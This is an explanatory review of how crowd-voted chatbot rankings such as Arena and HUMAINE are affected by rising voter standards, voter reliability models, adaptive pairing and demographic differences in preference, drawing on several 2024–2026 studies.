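If voters' standards rise, an unchanged chatbot should receive more "both are bad" votes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for this in the public record of Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only what they call frozen chatbots, meaning dated versions that developers promise not to change, such as gpt-4-0613, and chatbots whose weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) had been published. They left out names that could refer to a changing product, such as gemini-pro. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of frozen chatbots.

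Chen and colleagues gave each pair of chatbots its own baseline rate of "both are bad" votes and measured how that rate changed over time. Each pair is compared only with itself, even if a pair of weak chatbots has a much higher baseline than a pair of strong ones. The share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1% overall and rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). By August 2024, the estimated share for an unchanged pair was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023.

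Few pairs were on the site for that whole period. Most votes (92%) came in 2024, and a typical vote was on a pair that the site had offered for only about two months. The long-term estimate therefore combines many short, overlapping records. A simpler check uses the fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-to-late 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. Among the pairs with records of at least six months, the rise was slower but still clear, at 1.10 points a month.

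The additional "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, while the share of ties hardly changed. The stronger chatbot won about two thirds of the decisive votes. In 2024 this share showed no trend (an estimated change of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13), even though "both are bad" rose by about 14 points on the same pairs over those seven and a half months. If voters had become more careless, the stronger chatbot's share should have moved towards 50%, so on average they do not seem to have become worse at telling stronger chatbots from weaker ones. The share was less stable in 2023. It fell by up to 9.4 points during the first months, when there were few votes and few chatbots, and later recovered only partly.

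A rising standard may change that share. In the model that Chen and colleagues use, a voter rejects both answers if the better one falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes some decisive votes, and A might have won more of those than usual. The share stays exactly the same if the perceived quality of each answer varies around its chatbot's score according to a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. The quality of the better answer then does not depend on which chatbot wrote it, so a higher threshold removes the same proportion of A's wins and B's wins. Other distributions could shift the share slightly.

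The share of decisive votes on unchanged pairs fell by about 15 percentage points in 2024, as in the example above. Under the half-win rule, that fall would have reduced a lead of 76 rating points to about 58. It probably had little effect on the order of the chatbots. Scores that Chen and colleagues calculated from decisive votes alone had a correlation of 0.999 with scores that counted the other votes as half wins. But that correlation covers chatbots of very different strengths, so it would hardly change if a few close rivals at the top swapped places.

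### Prompts, versions and the website

Harder prompts could produce the same rise in "both are bad" votes, so Chen and colleagues tried to rule out that explanation. The public record omits the prompts' text but lists each prompt's language and length, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven labels such as "complexity" and "creativity". An AI assigned the labels by the same criteria throughout the period. Accounting for the prompts' language and content reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts with a single question and answer, the rise was still 1.30 points a month.

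People may also have asked harder questions in ways that the labels miss. Chen and colleagues estimated that unrecorded features of the prompts could explain the whole rise only if they predicted individual votes about twelve times as well as all the recorded features together. This estimate assumes that the unrecorded features were related to the trend as strongly as the recorded ones. Comparing verdicts on identical prompts would be a better test. The closest available data came from a set of frequently repeated prompts, where the rise was 1.61 points a month, but the standard error of 0.96 was too large for a firm conclusion.

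A company can also change how it runs a fixed chatbot, for instance by adding hidden instructions or limiting the length of answers. Such changes would often affect how much the chatbot writes. Chen and colleagues found eight chatbots whose answers had stayed about the same length, and pairs of these chatbots still had a rise of 1.16 points a month. This check would miss a change that made answers worse without changing their length.

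The website also changed during the study. The voting page's public code recorded 56 changes, eleven of them large. The rise was 2.61 points a month when measured only within the periods between large changes, and 1.03 when measured within the periods between all changes. The trend was upward in all 28 versions of the analysis, including those for prompts and chatbots, and statistically significant in all but the one with repeated prompts. The evidence that verdicts became harsher is therefore strong, but how quickly they did so is less certain.

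### Old voters and newcomers

Votes can become harsher on average because individual voters change or because different people start voting. Chen and colleagues followed voters by an identifier that Arena had derived from their network address. Among 24,508 identifiers with votes at least a month apart, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month within the same identifier. The rise was 2.30 points a month in a stricter comparison, limited to cases where the same identifier judged the same pair of chatbots more than a month apart, but this estimate is less precise because it comes from only 11,642 votes.

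Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. With each later month of arrival, a voter's first recorded vote on the same pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". Since these people had no earlier votes on record, Chen and colleagues suggest that they had formed higher standards elsewhere, as better AI became part of everyday life.

A network address does not reliably identify a person, however. Several people in an office can share one address, and one person can have different addresses at home and at work. A regular visitor with a new address would look like a newcomer, so some of the harshness among supposed newcomers could come from experienced voters. Later arrivals may also have differed from earlier ones in ways other than their experience with AI.

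The study draws on the psychologist Harry Helson's theory that people judge a thing against a reference point formed by similar things they have experienced. Arena's chatbots improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the site-wide share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, which is consistent with voters' standards rising about as fast as the quality of the answers.

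Chen and colleagues also checked whether a strong answer makes the next one look worse. Arena chooses the chatbots, so voters had no control over how good the previous pair was. Seeing a stronger chatbot in the previous comparison did not make the next verdict harsher, and in one version of the analysis the verdict was slightly milder. If better AI raises people's standards, the effect must build up over more than one comparison.

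The votes can't show that better AI was the cause. The average quality of Arena's chatbots rose almost in a straight line with time, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily over those months. The votes also can't distinguish a voter who demands more from one who reads more closely and notices more mistakes. Chen and colleagues call both "pickier". They suggest showing people stronger or weaker AI and then having everyone rate the same saved answers, some of which contain known mistakes. The data end in August 2024, so they don't show whether standards have kept rising since.

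### Frozen chatbots as anchors

Frozen chatbots can serve as anchors for "both are bad" votes, much as benchmark essays do for exam marks. Suppose the share of these votes on one chatbot's pairs rises from 15% to 22% in six months. If the share also rises by 6 points on pairs of frozen chatbots that don't include this one, only 1 of the 7 points is specific to it.

Chen and colleagues tested this correction on eighteen frozen chatbots with many votes. Without it, seventeen of them had a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, so a company tracking this rate could have concluded that its chatbot was getting worse. The average rise was 1.40 points a month. For each chatbot, Chen and colleagues then estimated the monthly changes from pairs that did not include it, and subtracted them. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Four chatbots still had a significant trend, three upward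 and one downward.

The correction's success shows that most of the change was common to all the chatbots, but it doesn't show what caused the change. The correction would remove the effect of prompts becoming harder overall, just as it would if voters became more severe overall. Frozen chatbots are also looser anchors than benchmark essays, because they write new answers to new prompts. A stricter anchor would be a saved prompt with two saved answers that the site shows to voters repeatedly.

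Arena could also ask every voter both which answer is better and whether each answer is acceptable, as Chen and colleagues recommend. It would then still record a preference when someone rejects both answers. They also advise publishing acceptance rates with and without the correction for changing standards. A developer needs the corrected rate to tell whether a chatbot has got worse, while a company checking whether its customers are satisfied today needs the uncorrected one, because the customers' higher standards are part of what it is trying to measure.

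## Can voting records reveal the effect of each individual voter?

A full model of votes needs a discrimination parameter for each voter and a taste parameter for each chatbot that the voter judges. To estimate these parameters, researchers need many votes from the same person and votes from different people on the same prompts, but Arena's records contain too few of both.

### Few votes per person

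The public Arena record that Chen and colleagues analysed holds about 1.8 million votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, an average of fewer than four each. Only 1,292 of the identifiers judged the same pair of frozen chatbots more than a month apart.

We can learn almost nothing from four votes about a voter's discrimination, which is how closely their choices follow the chatbots' scores. An average voter has a discrimination of 1, and someone who clicks at random has 0. Suppose the scores are already known and an average voter picks the stronger chatbot in each pair two thirds of the time. The standard error of that voter's estimated discrimination is then about 3.06/√n, where n is the number of votes. After four votes it is 1.5, too large to distinguish an average voter from a random clicker. After 50 votes it is 0.43, and the 95% interval for an average voter still runs from about 0.15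 to 1.85.

Measuring a voter's taste for particular chatbots takes even more votes. If a site offers 100 chatbots with equal chances of appearing, a person who votes 50 times will see each one about once.

### Is it the person or the prompt?

The other problem is that voters write their own prompts, and more votes would not solve it. In an invented example, Anna asks only programming questions, Ben asks only for poems, and both vote thousands of times on chatbots A and B. Anna picks A 70% of the time, and Ben picks it 30% of the time.

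Anna may prefer A's answers and Ben may prefer B's, whatever the subject. Or they may have the same taste, but A is better at programming and B is better at poetry. The table shows how often each voter would pick A under each explanation.

| Voter and prompt | Recorded votes | If tastes differ | If chatbots' skills differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, programming | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Ben, poetry | 30% | 30% | 30% |
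| Anna, poetry | none | 70% | 30% |
| Ben, programming | none | 30% | 70% |

Both explanations fit the recorded votes perfectly and differ only about votes that Anna and Ben never cast. The formula for a vote always adds the voter-by-model term to the prompt-by-model term, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the predictions for the recorded votes. The same problem arises when two examiners mark essays from separate schools, because a difference in marks could come from the examiners or from the essays.

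Which explanation is right matters if Ben ever needs help with a program. He should switch to A if the chatbots differ in skill, but he would probably still prefer B if people differ in taste.

Real voters are less specialised, so a researcher could group prompts by type and compare different people's votes within each type. But programming prompts include both a beginner's homework and an expert's compiler question, and different chatbots may handle them best. Published data also limit such comparisons. Chen and colleagues had voter identifiers but no prompt texts, while *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) used an Arena dataset that doesn't identify the voters.

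### One discrimination for each voter

An early set of 33,000 Arena conversations does include both the text and a voter identifier. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to estimate each voter's discrimination together with the chatbots' scores. They multiplied the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by the voter's discrimination, which could be negative. They fitted all the votes at once, as Arena does now. The original Elo method updates scores after every vote, so its result depends on the order of the votes.

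Reversing the sign of every score and every discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged, so a ranking and its reverse fit the votes equally well. Liu and colleagues chose between them by requiring the discriminations to add up to 1, assuming that most people vote responsibly. When they dropped this rule, two of five runs gave one order and three gave the reverse.

The conversations came from about 13,000 network addresses between April and June 2023. Liu and colleagues kept only voters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people, 4,321 votes and 20 chatbots. They used AUC to measure how well the model predicted votes. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Adding the voters' discriminations raised AUC from 0.750 to 0.758. The reported margin for each figure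 is about 0.007 either way, so the gain is small even among the people with the most votes.

They then altered the votes of up to half the voters to test whether the method could detect the changes. Some simulated voters reversed all their choices, some declared every comparison a tie, and some mixed several kinds of bad voting. The all-tie voters hardly affected any method's ranking. In the other cases, the new method reduced inconsistency in the ranking to 30% of its level under the ordinary methods. It also identified the altered voters with an F1 score of up to 95%, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

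Real careless voters would be harder to detect than the simulated ones. In the simulation's "random" condition, a vote for A always changed to either a tie or a vote for B, with equal chances, which biased these voters against their original choices. Someone who truly clicks at random would still agree with the common ranking about half the time.

### Tests with AI judges

Two papers from 2026 use the same idea to combine the verdicts of several AI judges. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) multiply the score gap by a discrimination for each judge but allow only positive values, arguing that AI judges rarely work against the ranking on purpose and differ mainly in how well they notice small differences. Crowd-BT, an older model for online workers, instead estimates how often each person's choice is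 the reverse of what it should be.

In Xu and colleagues' simulations, confidence intervals that ignored differences between judges missed the true scores more often as votes accumulated, because the intervals kept shrinking around the wrong values. Xu and colleagues also had ten AI judges compare answers from early Arena conversations. Giving each judge its own discrimination parameter raised the rank correlation with a human-vote ranking from 0.970 to 0.996 and moved GPT-4 from third place to first.

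Another test combined six weaker judges with two stronger ones. The weighting method raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, but the reference came from the same method applied to more data, which gave the method an advantage.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, call their version BT-sigma. It divides the score gap by a number for each judge, and a larger number means a less discriminating judge. It also uses the probability an AI judge assigns to each answer, whereas Arena records only a choice. The paper checks the estimates for judges without relying on whether they agree with each other, by counting cycles, in which a judge contradicts itself by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Judges with more cycles also tended to be less discriminating according to BT-sigma.

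These numbers are much easier to estimate for AI judges than for Arena's visitors, because an AI judge can compare every pair a researcher gives it. Xu and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true values, but the proof assumes that every judge has some chance of seeing every pair of chatbots. Their theory doesn't yet cover judges whose comparisons rarely overlap or pairings that depend on earlier results, which they leave to future work.

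### When a minority looks unreliable

The main objection to these models is that they can give a low score to a voter whose taste is merely unusual. They measure how well each voter tells stronger chatbots from weaker ones, using the common ranking as the standard, and the majority largely determines that ranking.

Suppose 80 voters prefer A to B with log-odds of 1, and 20 equally careful voters prefer B to A with log-odds of 1. If they all vote equally often, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of about 99 rating points. With enough votes from each person, am-ELO would give the 20 minority voters a negative discrimination and A a lead of 174 points, the same as its lead among the majority alone. Each minority vote for B would raise A's score, because the formula treats those voters as tending to pick the worse answer.

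Other tastes are mostly unrelated to the common ranking. A voter who always picks the answer with more historical detail might choose the higher-ranked chatbot only half the time. That voter would have a discrimination near zero, the same as someone who clicks at random, and the ranking would give both almost no weight.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a platform could warn or exclude voters with low discrimination and reward voters in proportion to their discrimination. In practice, this would reward people for agreeing with the majority. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mostly captures sharpness and agreement with other voters and leaves out much of what a voter can do. Xu and colleagues similarly warn against reading discrimination as "objective correctness".

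The affinity terms that Katoch and colleagues use would represent a voter's taste for a chatbot instead of treating it as noise. But a site with 100 chatbots would require 100 of these terms for every voter. Researchers can estimate them for an AI judge that makes thousands of comparisons, or for a large group of people, but not for a visitor who votes four times.

### How common are careless votes?

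Some votes deserve less weight. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, point out that people come to Arena for free access to chatbots and gain nothing by voting carefully. They distinguish apathetic votes, cast without caring about the result, from arbitrary ones, where people try their best but neither response is clearly better.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the damage from apathetic voting by taking 55,000 Arena votes on 64 chatbots and replacing some of them with random ones. With 10% random votes, two of the three chatbots they followed changed rank: Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th and Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st. The third, Llama-2-7b-chat, stayed 21st.

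These changes are probably due largely to the small dataset. With 5% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat had fallen two places instead of rising. The three chatbots together appeared in less than a tenth of the comparisons, so a few altered votes could reorder chatbots with similar scores. In a much larger dataset, 10% random votes would mainly narrow the gaps between scores, for example shrinking a lead of 0.4 log-odds units to about 0.36.

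Nobody knows how many Arena votes are random, and Zhao and colleagues found no studies of ordinary visitors' behaviour that could be used to estimate the share. Disagreement between voters doesn't reliably indicate random voting, because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to compare chatbot answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. Their agreement was between −0.12 and 0.27 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

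Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the overall rankings that different users' votes imply, since people often agree more about chatbots in general than about single answers. This would help find frequent voters who click at random, but it could also flag someone with unusual taste. They also propose asking voters to explain their choices, which might make people think harder or skip the vote.

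A more direct test is to show people the same two saved answers again weeks later, with the sides swapped. A random clicker would make the same choice half the time, and someone who always clicks the left answer would choose the other answer every time. A person with a firm but unusual taste would usually repeat their choice. With ten repeated pairs, a random clicker has about a 1% chance of matching at least nine earlier choices.

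This test isn't possible with Arena's public voting records. When someone votes on the same chatbots again, the prompt and answers are usually new, so a different choice doesn't necessarily mean the voter was careless.

### Misfitting judges in schools

Schools have used a similar voting method, called comparative judgement, to assess pupils' work. Teachers or examiners read two pieces and pick the better one. Researchers who use the method have long had to deal with judges who disagree with everyone else.

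In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays from an exam in England usually taken at about age 17. They made 3,519 comparisons, or about 153 per judge. Whitehouse and Pollitt calculated each judge's infit, which is high when many of the judge's choices are surprising. The average infit was 0.78, and they called a judge misfitting if their infit was more than two standard deviations above the average. One judge exceeded this limit, and three more exceeded a stricter limit of one standard deviation.

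These judges do not seem to have been careless, since judges with high infit tended to take longer over their decisions (the correlation between infit and a judge's median time per comparison was 0.60). Judges who taught only younger pupils had an average infit of 1.19, compared with 0.67 for those who taught only at the level of the exam. Whitehouse and Pollitt concluded that the misfitting judges were using different criteria. They write that the organisers of a high-stakes exam could give such a judge feedback and let them continue, remove them from the session, or have others repeat their comparisons.

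Arena has less reason than an exam board to remove someone for using different criteria. An exam board can enforce its own criteria because it decides what a good geography essay should contain, while Arena asks people what they prefer.

Infit would also work less well on Arena, where contests are often close. If the model gives A a two-thirds chance of winning, a random clicker's infit averages only 1.25. Even a voter who picks A one third of the time averages 1.5. No More Marking, which runs comparative judgement for schools, warns that infit depends on the type of work and the number of decisions. For primary schools, it suggests suspecting inconsistency when infit is above 2.18 for judges with up to 20 decisions, or above 1.74 for those with more. The random clicker in this example would usually fall below both limits.

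### Can the choice of pairs make a ranking look too reliable?

Whitehouse and Pollitt reported a scale separation reliability of 0.97 for their geography ranking. This is the share of the variation in the estimated scores that isn't due to estimation error. The scores had a standard deviation of 4.96 and a typical error of 0.81, which gives 1 − 0.81²/4.96² = 0.97.

Their software paired the essays adaptively. After a random first round, it matched essays with the same number of wins, and later those with similar estimated scores. This avoids spending time on pairs with an obvious winner. However, *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can greatly inflate scale separation reliability, giving values above 0.8 even for random data.

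For example, suppose 16 essays are equally good and a coin decides every comparison. Eight win the first round by luck and then face each other. Four win again, and two of those win a third time. The scoring model gives these two very high scores because they seem to have beaten strong opponents, although their opponents were only lucky. Repeated bad luck likewise produces very low scores. The scores spread out, and the reliability formula counts much of that spread as real differences in quality.

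*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* is more favorable to the method, but it also describes a problem with the adaptive part of the algorithm under certain conditions.

Arena has used adaptive pairing too. Katoch and colleagues cite its founders as saying this reduced the comparisons needed by 54%. Arena has also shown new chatbots more often. When Zhao and colleagues sent 100 prompts to the site in October 2024, two chatbots released two days later wrote 20% of the answers.

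The warning about inflated reliability probably matters little for Arena's main ranking. Each geography essay was compared only about 12 times, so chance results in early comparisons could have a lasting effect, but a chatbot needs at least 1,000 votes to enter Arena's text ranking. Arena also reports confidence intervals instead of scale separation reliability, and it now usually gives public chatbots equal chances of appearing. The risk would be greater in a small ranking where pairs were chosen based on a few early votes.

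Adaptive pairing also makes it harder to study the voters. Close contests help rank chatbots, but they provide little information about a voter's discrimination, because even a very discerning voter picks each side about half the time. Estimating a voter's discrimination takes about twenty times as many votes when the chatbots are 25 rating points apart as when the stronger one wins two thirds of the time.

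Comparative judgement researchers also use a simpler check, split-halves reliability, which divides the judges into two groups and compares the two rankings. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, examined both kinds of reliability in 101 datasets to advise researchers on how many judges and comparisons they need. Arena's data should be split by voter rather than by vote, so that each person's votes all fall in the same half. Even then, two random halves would share any taste unusually common among Arena's visitors.

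### A design that could separate voters from prompts

A platform could separate voters' tastes from the effect of their prompts by saving some prompts with two answers each and showing them to many voters. If Anna and Ben both judged the same programming answers and poems, their votes would show whether taste or prompts explained the difference between them. Voters wouldn't all have to judge every pair of answers, as long as the pairs they judged overlapped enough to connect their votes. The platform would also need an account or another lasting identifier for each voter, since network addresses don't reliably identify people.

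To plan such a design, testing researchers first run a generalizability study to estimate how much of the variation comes from raters, tasks and other sources. They then use those estimates in a decision study to calculate how many raters and tasks they need. Sunkavalli used both in the audit of AI essay markers.

For a lead of chatbot A over chatbot B, the calculation is roughly:

variance of the estimated lead = V(voters) / number of voters + V(prompts) / number of prompts + V(votes) / number of votes

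V(voters) is how much the lead varies between people, V(prompts) is how much it varies between prompts, and V(votes) is the remaining variation in single votes. This example uses invented values of 0.25 for V(voters) and 0.64 for V(prompts), and a value of 4 for V(votes), which is about right for a close contest. All three are in squared log-odds units. The table compares four ways to collect 10,000 votes on one pair of chatbots.

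| Design | Standard error in rating points | Separates taste from prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 voters judge the same 10 prompts | 44 | Yes |
| 100 voters judge the same 100 prompts | 17 | Yes |
| 1,000 voters each judge 10 of 1,000 shared prompts | 6 | Yes |
| 1,000 voters each write 10 prompts | 5 | No |

If the platform uses only ten prompts, one model's measured lead over another depends too much on which prompts it happened to choose. With 1,000 shared prompts, each judged by ten people, researchers can measure the lead almost as precisely as when voters write their own prompts, and they can also separate the effect of voters' tastes from the effect of the prompts.

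Ten votes are still too few to measure one person's taste accurately, but with ten votes each from a thousand people, researchers could estimate how widely tastes vary. In this example, the true standard deviation between voters is 0.5, and the estimate would usually fall between about 0.43 and 0.56. Researchers could use that estimate to calculate how uncertain the ranking is without labelling any individual as unreliable.

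Researchers should show some of the saved answers to the same voters again after a few weeks, to distinguish a lasting reaction to a particular answer from a careless choice.

One drawback of shared prompts is that voters lack context they would have for their own. Someone who asks for a letter to their own landlord knows the facts and what the letter has to achieve, but a stranger comparing the same two letters has to guess. A platform could therefore keep most votes on visitors' own prompts, use shared ones for a small part of its traffic, and check whether the same people show similar tastes on both.

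## How much do groups of people disagree, and is it enough to reorder the models?

A platform can compare groups of voters even if it can't measure one voter's taste, because each group casts thousands of votes. Arena's public data don't include its visitors' age or background, so the best evidence comes from HUMAINE, a smaller ranking for which Prolific pays people to vote and records these details.

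### A ranking with recruited voters

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK to compare 28 chatbots. They balanced the sample across 22 groups, each combining a country with an age band, an ethnicity or a political affiliation, such as Americans aged 18–34 or Labour supporters in the UK. One person could belong to several groups. Each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

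Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous chatbots, which answered side by side. They could judge the chatbots only after at least three turns, and the median conversation lasted six. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly. Prolific removed anyone with three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample. At the end, participants chose the better chatbot or a tie on task performance, communication style, conversational flow and trustworthiness, and then overall.

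The scoring model extends the Bradley–Terry formula. Each chatbot has a baseline score θ and an adjustment u for each group, which is a voter-by-model interaction for groups instead of individuals. For a given participant, A's advantage over B is:

η = (θA − θB) + (uA − uB)/√3

Here uA is the sum of chatbot A's adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics, and dividing by √3 keeps that sum on the same scale as a single adjustment. The chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are proportional to exp(η), ν and exp(−η), where ν measures how readily people declare a tie. When the two chatbots are evenly matched, a ν of 0.22 produces ties 10% of the time and a ν of 3.7 produces them 65% of the time.

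Each group casts too few votes per chatbot for its results to be reliable alone, so the model uses partial pooling. It estimates how much the adjustments vary by age group, ethnicity and political group, and shrinks each adjustment towards zero, strongly where groups mostly agree and weakly where they differ consistently. For the overall ranking, the model also reweights the groups to match census figures.

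Adding up the three adjustments leaves out any taste specific to a combination of characteristics, such as one that only older Democrats share. Petrova and colleagues checked for this in tie rates and found that these combinations accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation, depending on the country and the pair of characteristics, though some of the combined groups were tiny.

### Younger and older participants

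Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots. Petrova and colleagues compared each chatbot's rank within each group to its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, was the clearest example. Among people aged 18–34, it ranked first in the US and second in the UK. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in both countries. Gemini had a 95.6% chance of being the best overall, but that probability describes the average over the whole population, and young Americans still ranked Magistral above it.

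Older participants also declared more ties. On the overall question, the tie rate rose from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest. With around 4,000 comparisons in each age group, this difference of 2.8 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Ties rose from 32% to 39% on task performance but stayed between 17% and 20% on communication style.

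The choice of question mattered even more for ties. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may be equally safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely test their safety. The question could also change a chatbot's rank as much as the age group did. xAI's Grok 3 ranked second on task performance but eighth on communication style.

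### How much of the difference is chance?

Petrova and colleagues don't report their estimates of how much the adjustments vary, or margins of error for the group rankings, but the group sizes allow a rough estimate of those margins. Each group has about 2,200 comparisons between two chatbots, so every chatbot appears about 160 times. Its score within that group has a standard error of about 28 rating points, which gives a 95% interval of about 54 points either way. In December 2025, Arena published a similar interval, 47 points either way, for a chatbot with 179 votes in one of its smaller rankings. That chatbot's rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th.

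If the 28 chatbots' true scores were evenly spaced over 200 to 300 points and every group had the same taste, rankings based only on each group's own votes would still place a chatbot two or three places from its true rank on average, by chance. The reported shifts for politics and ethnicity are smaller, probably because partial pooling removed much of the noise. The model's prior, set before any votes are counted, puts a typical group adjustment at about 17 rating points. With that prior, partial pooling would shrink a difference seen in one group by roughly three quarters, and the remaining noise would move a chatbot by half a place to one place.

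Chance could therefore account for much of the 1.3 places for ethnicity and the 1.5 for politics. An earlier article on the project, Hugging Face's *HUMAINE* (2025), described moderate disagreement between ethnic groups and little between political groups. The later paper has the opposite order, so the difference between the two figures is probably too small to interpret.

The shift for age is harder to attribute to chance. The age groups are about as large as the others, so they should have about as much noise before pooling. If noise produced the entire 1.3-place shift for ethnicity and an equal shift for age, real differences alone would have to produce a shift of about 2.5 places to give the 2.8 observed for age, because independent shifts partly cancel. The 2.5 is an upper estimate, since pooling removes less noise where groups appear to differ more, which could leave more noise in the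 age shift. Magistral also does worse with older people in both countries, which suggests a real difference, although Petrova and colleagues chose it from 28 chatbots as a striking example.

Participants chose their own topics, so even a real difference between age groups may come from each group favouring topics that suit a particular chatbot, rather than from a difference in taste.

All three authors work for Prolific, which sells researchers access to participants. Prolific promotes its "diverse, representative pool of verified participants" in *Beyond Technical Evals*, so it benefits from the conclusion that rankings need such people. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* did pass review at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, which published it in 2026. Prolific has also since published results that make demographic groups look less important.

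### Small tilts and large groups

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 chatbots and votes up to June 2026. In these data, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judge chatbots. Yet some chatbots' ranks differ by three to four places between the US and the UK. DeepSeek's chatbots and Qwen's flagship rank higher in the US, while Anthropic's Claude Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-chat models rank higher in the UK.

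These findings are compatible. Suppose 53% of Americans and 47% of Britons choose chatbot A over chatbot B. Country explains less than half a percent of the variance in individual choices, and guessing a person's vote from their country would be right only 53% of the time. But A leads by 21 rating points in the US and trails by 21 in the UK. Across thousands of votes, a small difference in preference is enough to change the order of two similar chatbots.

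People differ more in how readily they declare a tie than in which chatbot they pick. When Prolific tried to predict whether a participant would declare a tie, knowing the person's earlier votes raised the AUC from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70. Information about the person hardly helped predict which chatbot they would pick.

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) split Arena's votes by the language of the prompt and calculated how often two language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would disagree about which of two chatbots was better. For the five most disputed pairs of chatbots, the groups would disagree 42–47% of the time. For example, voters in several languages clearly favoured Gemini 2.0 Flash over Claude Opus 4 Thinking, although Claude was the stronger chatbot overall.

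The percentages are weak evidence. If two chatbots were equally good in every language, two groups would get opposite results by chance about half the time, and these five pairs are the most extreme of many. A chatbot may also write better Polish than its rival, which would be a difference in skill rather than in voters' taste. Results from small language groups are also uncertain. In an Arena ranking for French prompts, a Meta chatbot came first with 333 votes, but its score had a margin of error of 33 points and its rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 53rd.

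### Experts and crowdworkers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared two groups that had judged the same saved answers. The dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six chatbots. Two crowdworkers and two experts, whom the dataset's creators had screened, judged each pair.

The two experts disagreed on about half the pairs, so a majority verdict often depended on a tie-breaking rule. Jha avoided such rules in the main analysis by using only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting "tie" as a verdict, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

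Jha nevertheless got identical rankings of the six chatbots from the experts' verdicts and the crowdworkers'. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 answer pairs, but their verdicts also ranked six other chatbots in the same order.

Some of the 9.2% comes from chance, because two people are a very small sample of each pool. Suppose 80% of experts and 80% of crowdworkers would choose answer A over answer B. Two people from either pool will occasionally both choose B. Among pairs of answers where the two experts agree with each other and the two crowdworkers do too, the experts and crowdworkers would choose opposite answers 11% of the time, even though the two pools have identical preferences. Much of the 9.2% may therefore be ordinary disagreement between individuals. That disagreement still matters to anyone who uses the verdict on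 each pair separately, for instance to train a chatbot.

### Why the ranking stayed the same

Most reversals cancel out when a ranking averages over many pairs. Suppose experts and crowdworkers each judge 1,000 pairs of answers from chatbots A and B, and pick opposite winners on 92. If the crowdworkers prefer A on 46 of these and B on the other 46, A's win rate is the same in both groups. If they prefer A on 56 and B on 36, A's win rate is 2 percentage points higher among crowdworkers.

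Jha found that, after this cancelling, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the six chatbots' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Given how often the pools disagreed, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 to 1 point, so experts and crowdworkers seem to have somewhat different preferences.

Two chatbots swap places only if the lower one's shift exceeds the higher one's by more than the gap between them. The difference between two chatbots' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The closest pair in the ranking was 0.8 points apart, or 0.31 standard deviations, which gives a 38% chance of a swap, assuming a normal distribution. Another neighbouring pair was 11.1 points apart and would have almost no chance of swapping.

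Jha extended this calculation to larger rankings by spacing more chatbots evenly over the same range of win rates, about 20 points:

| Chatbots in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |
| 50 | 0.4 points | nearly 100% |

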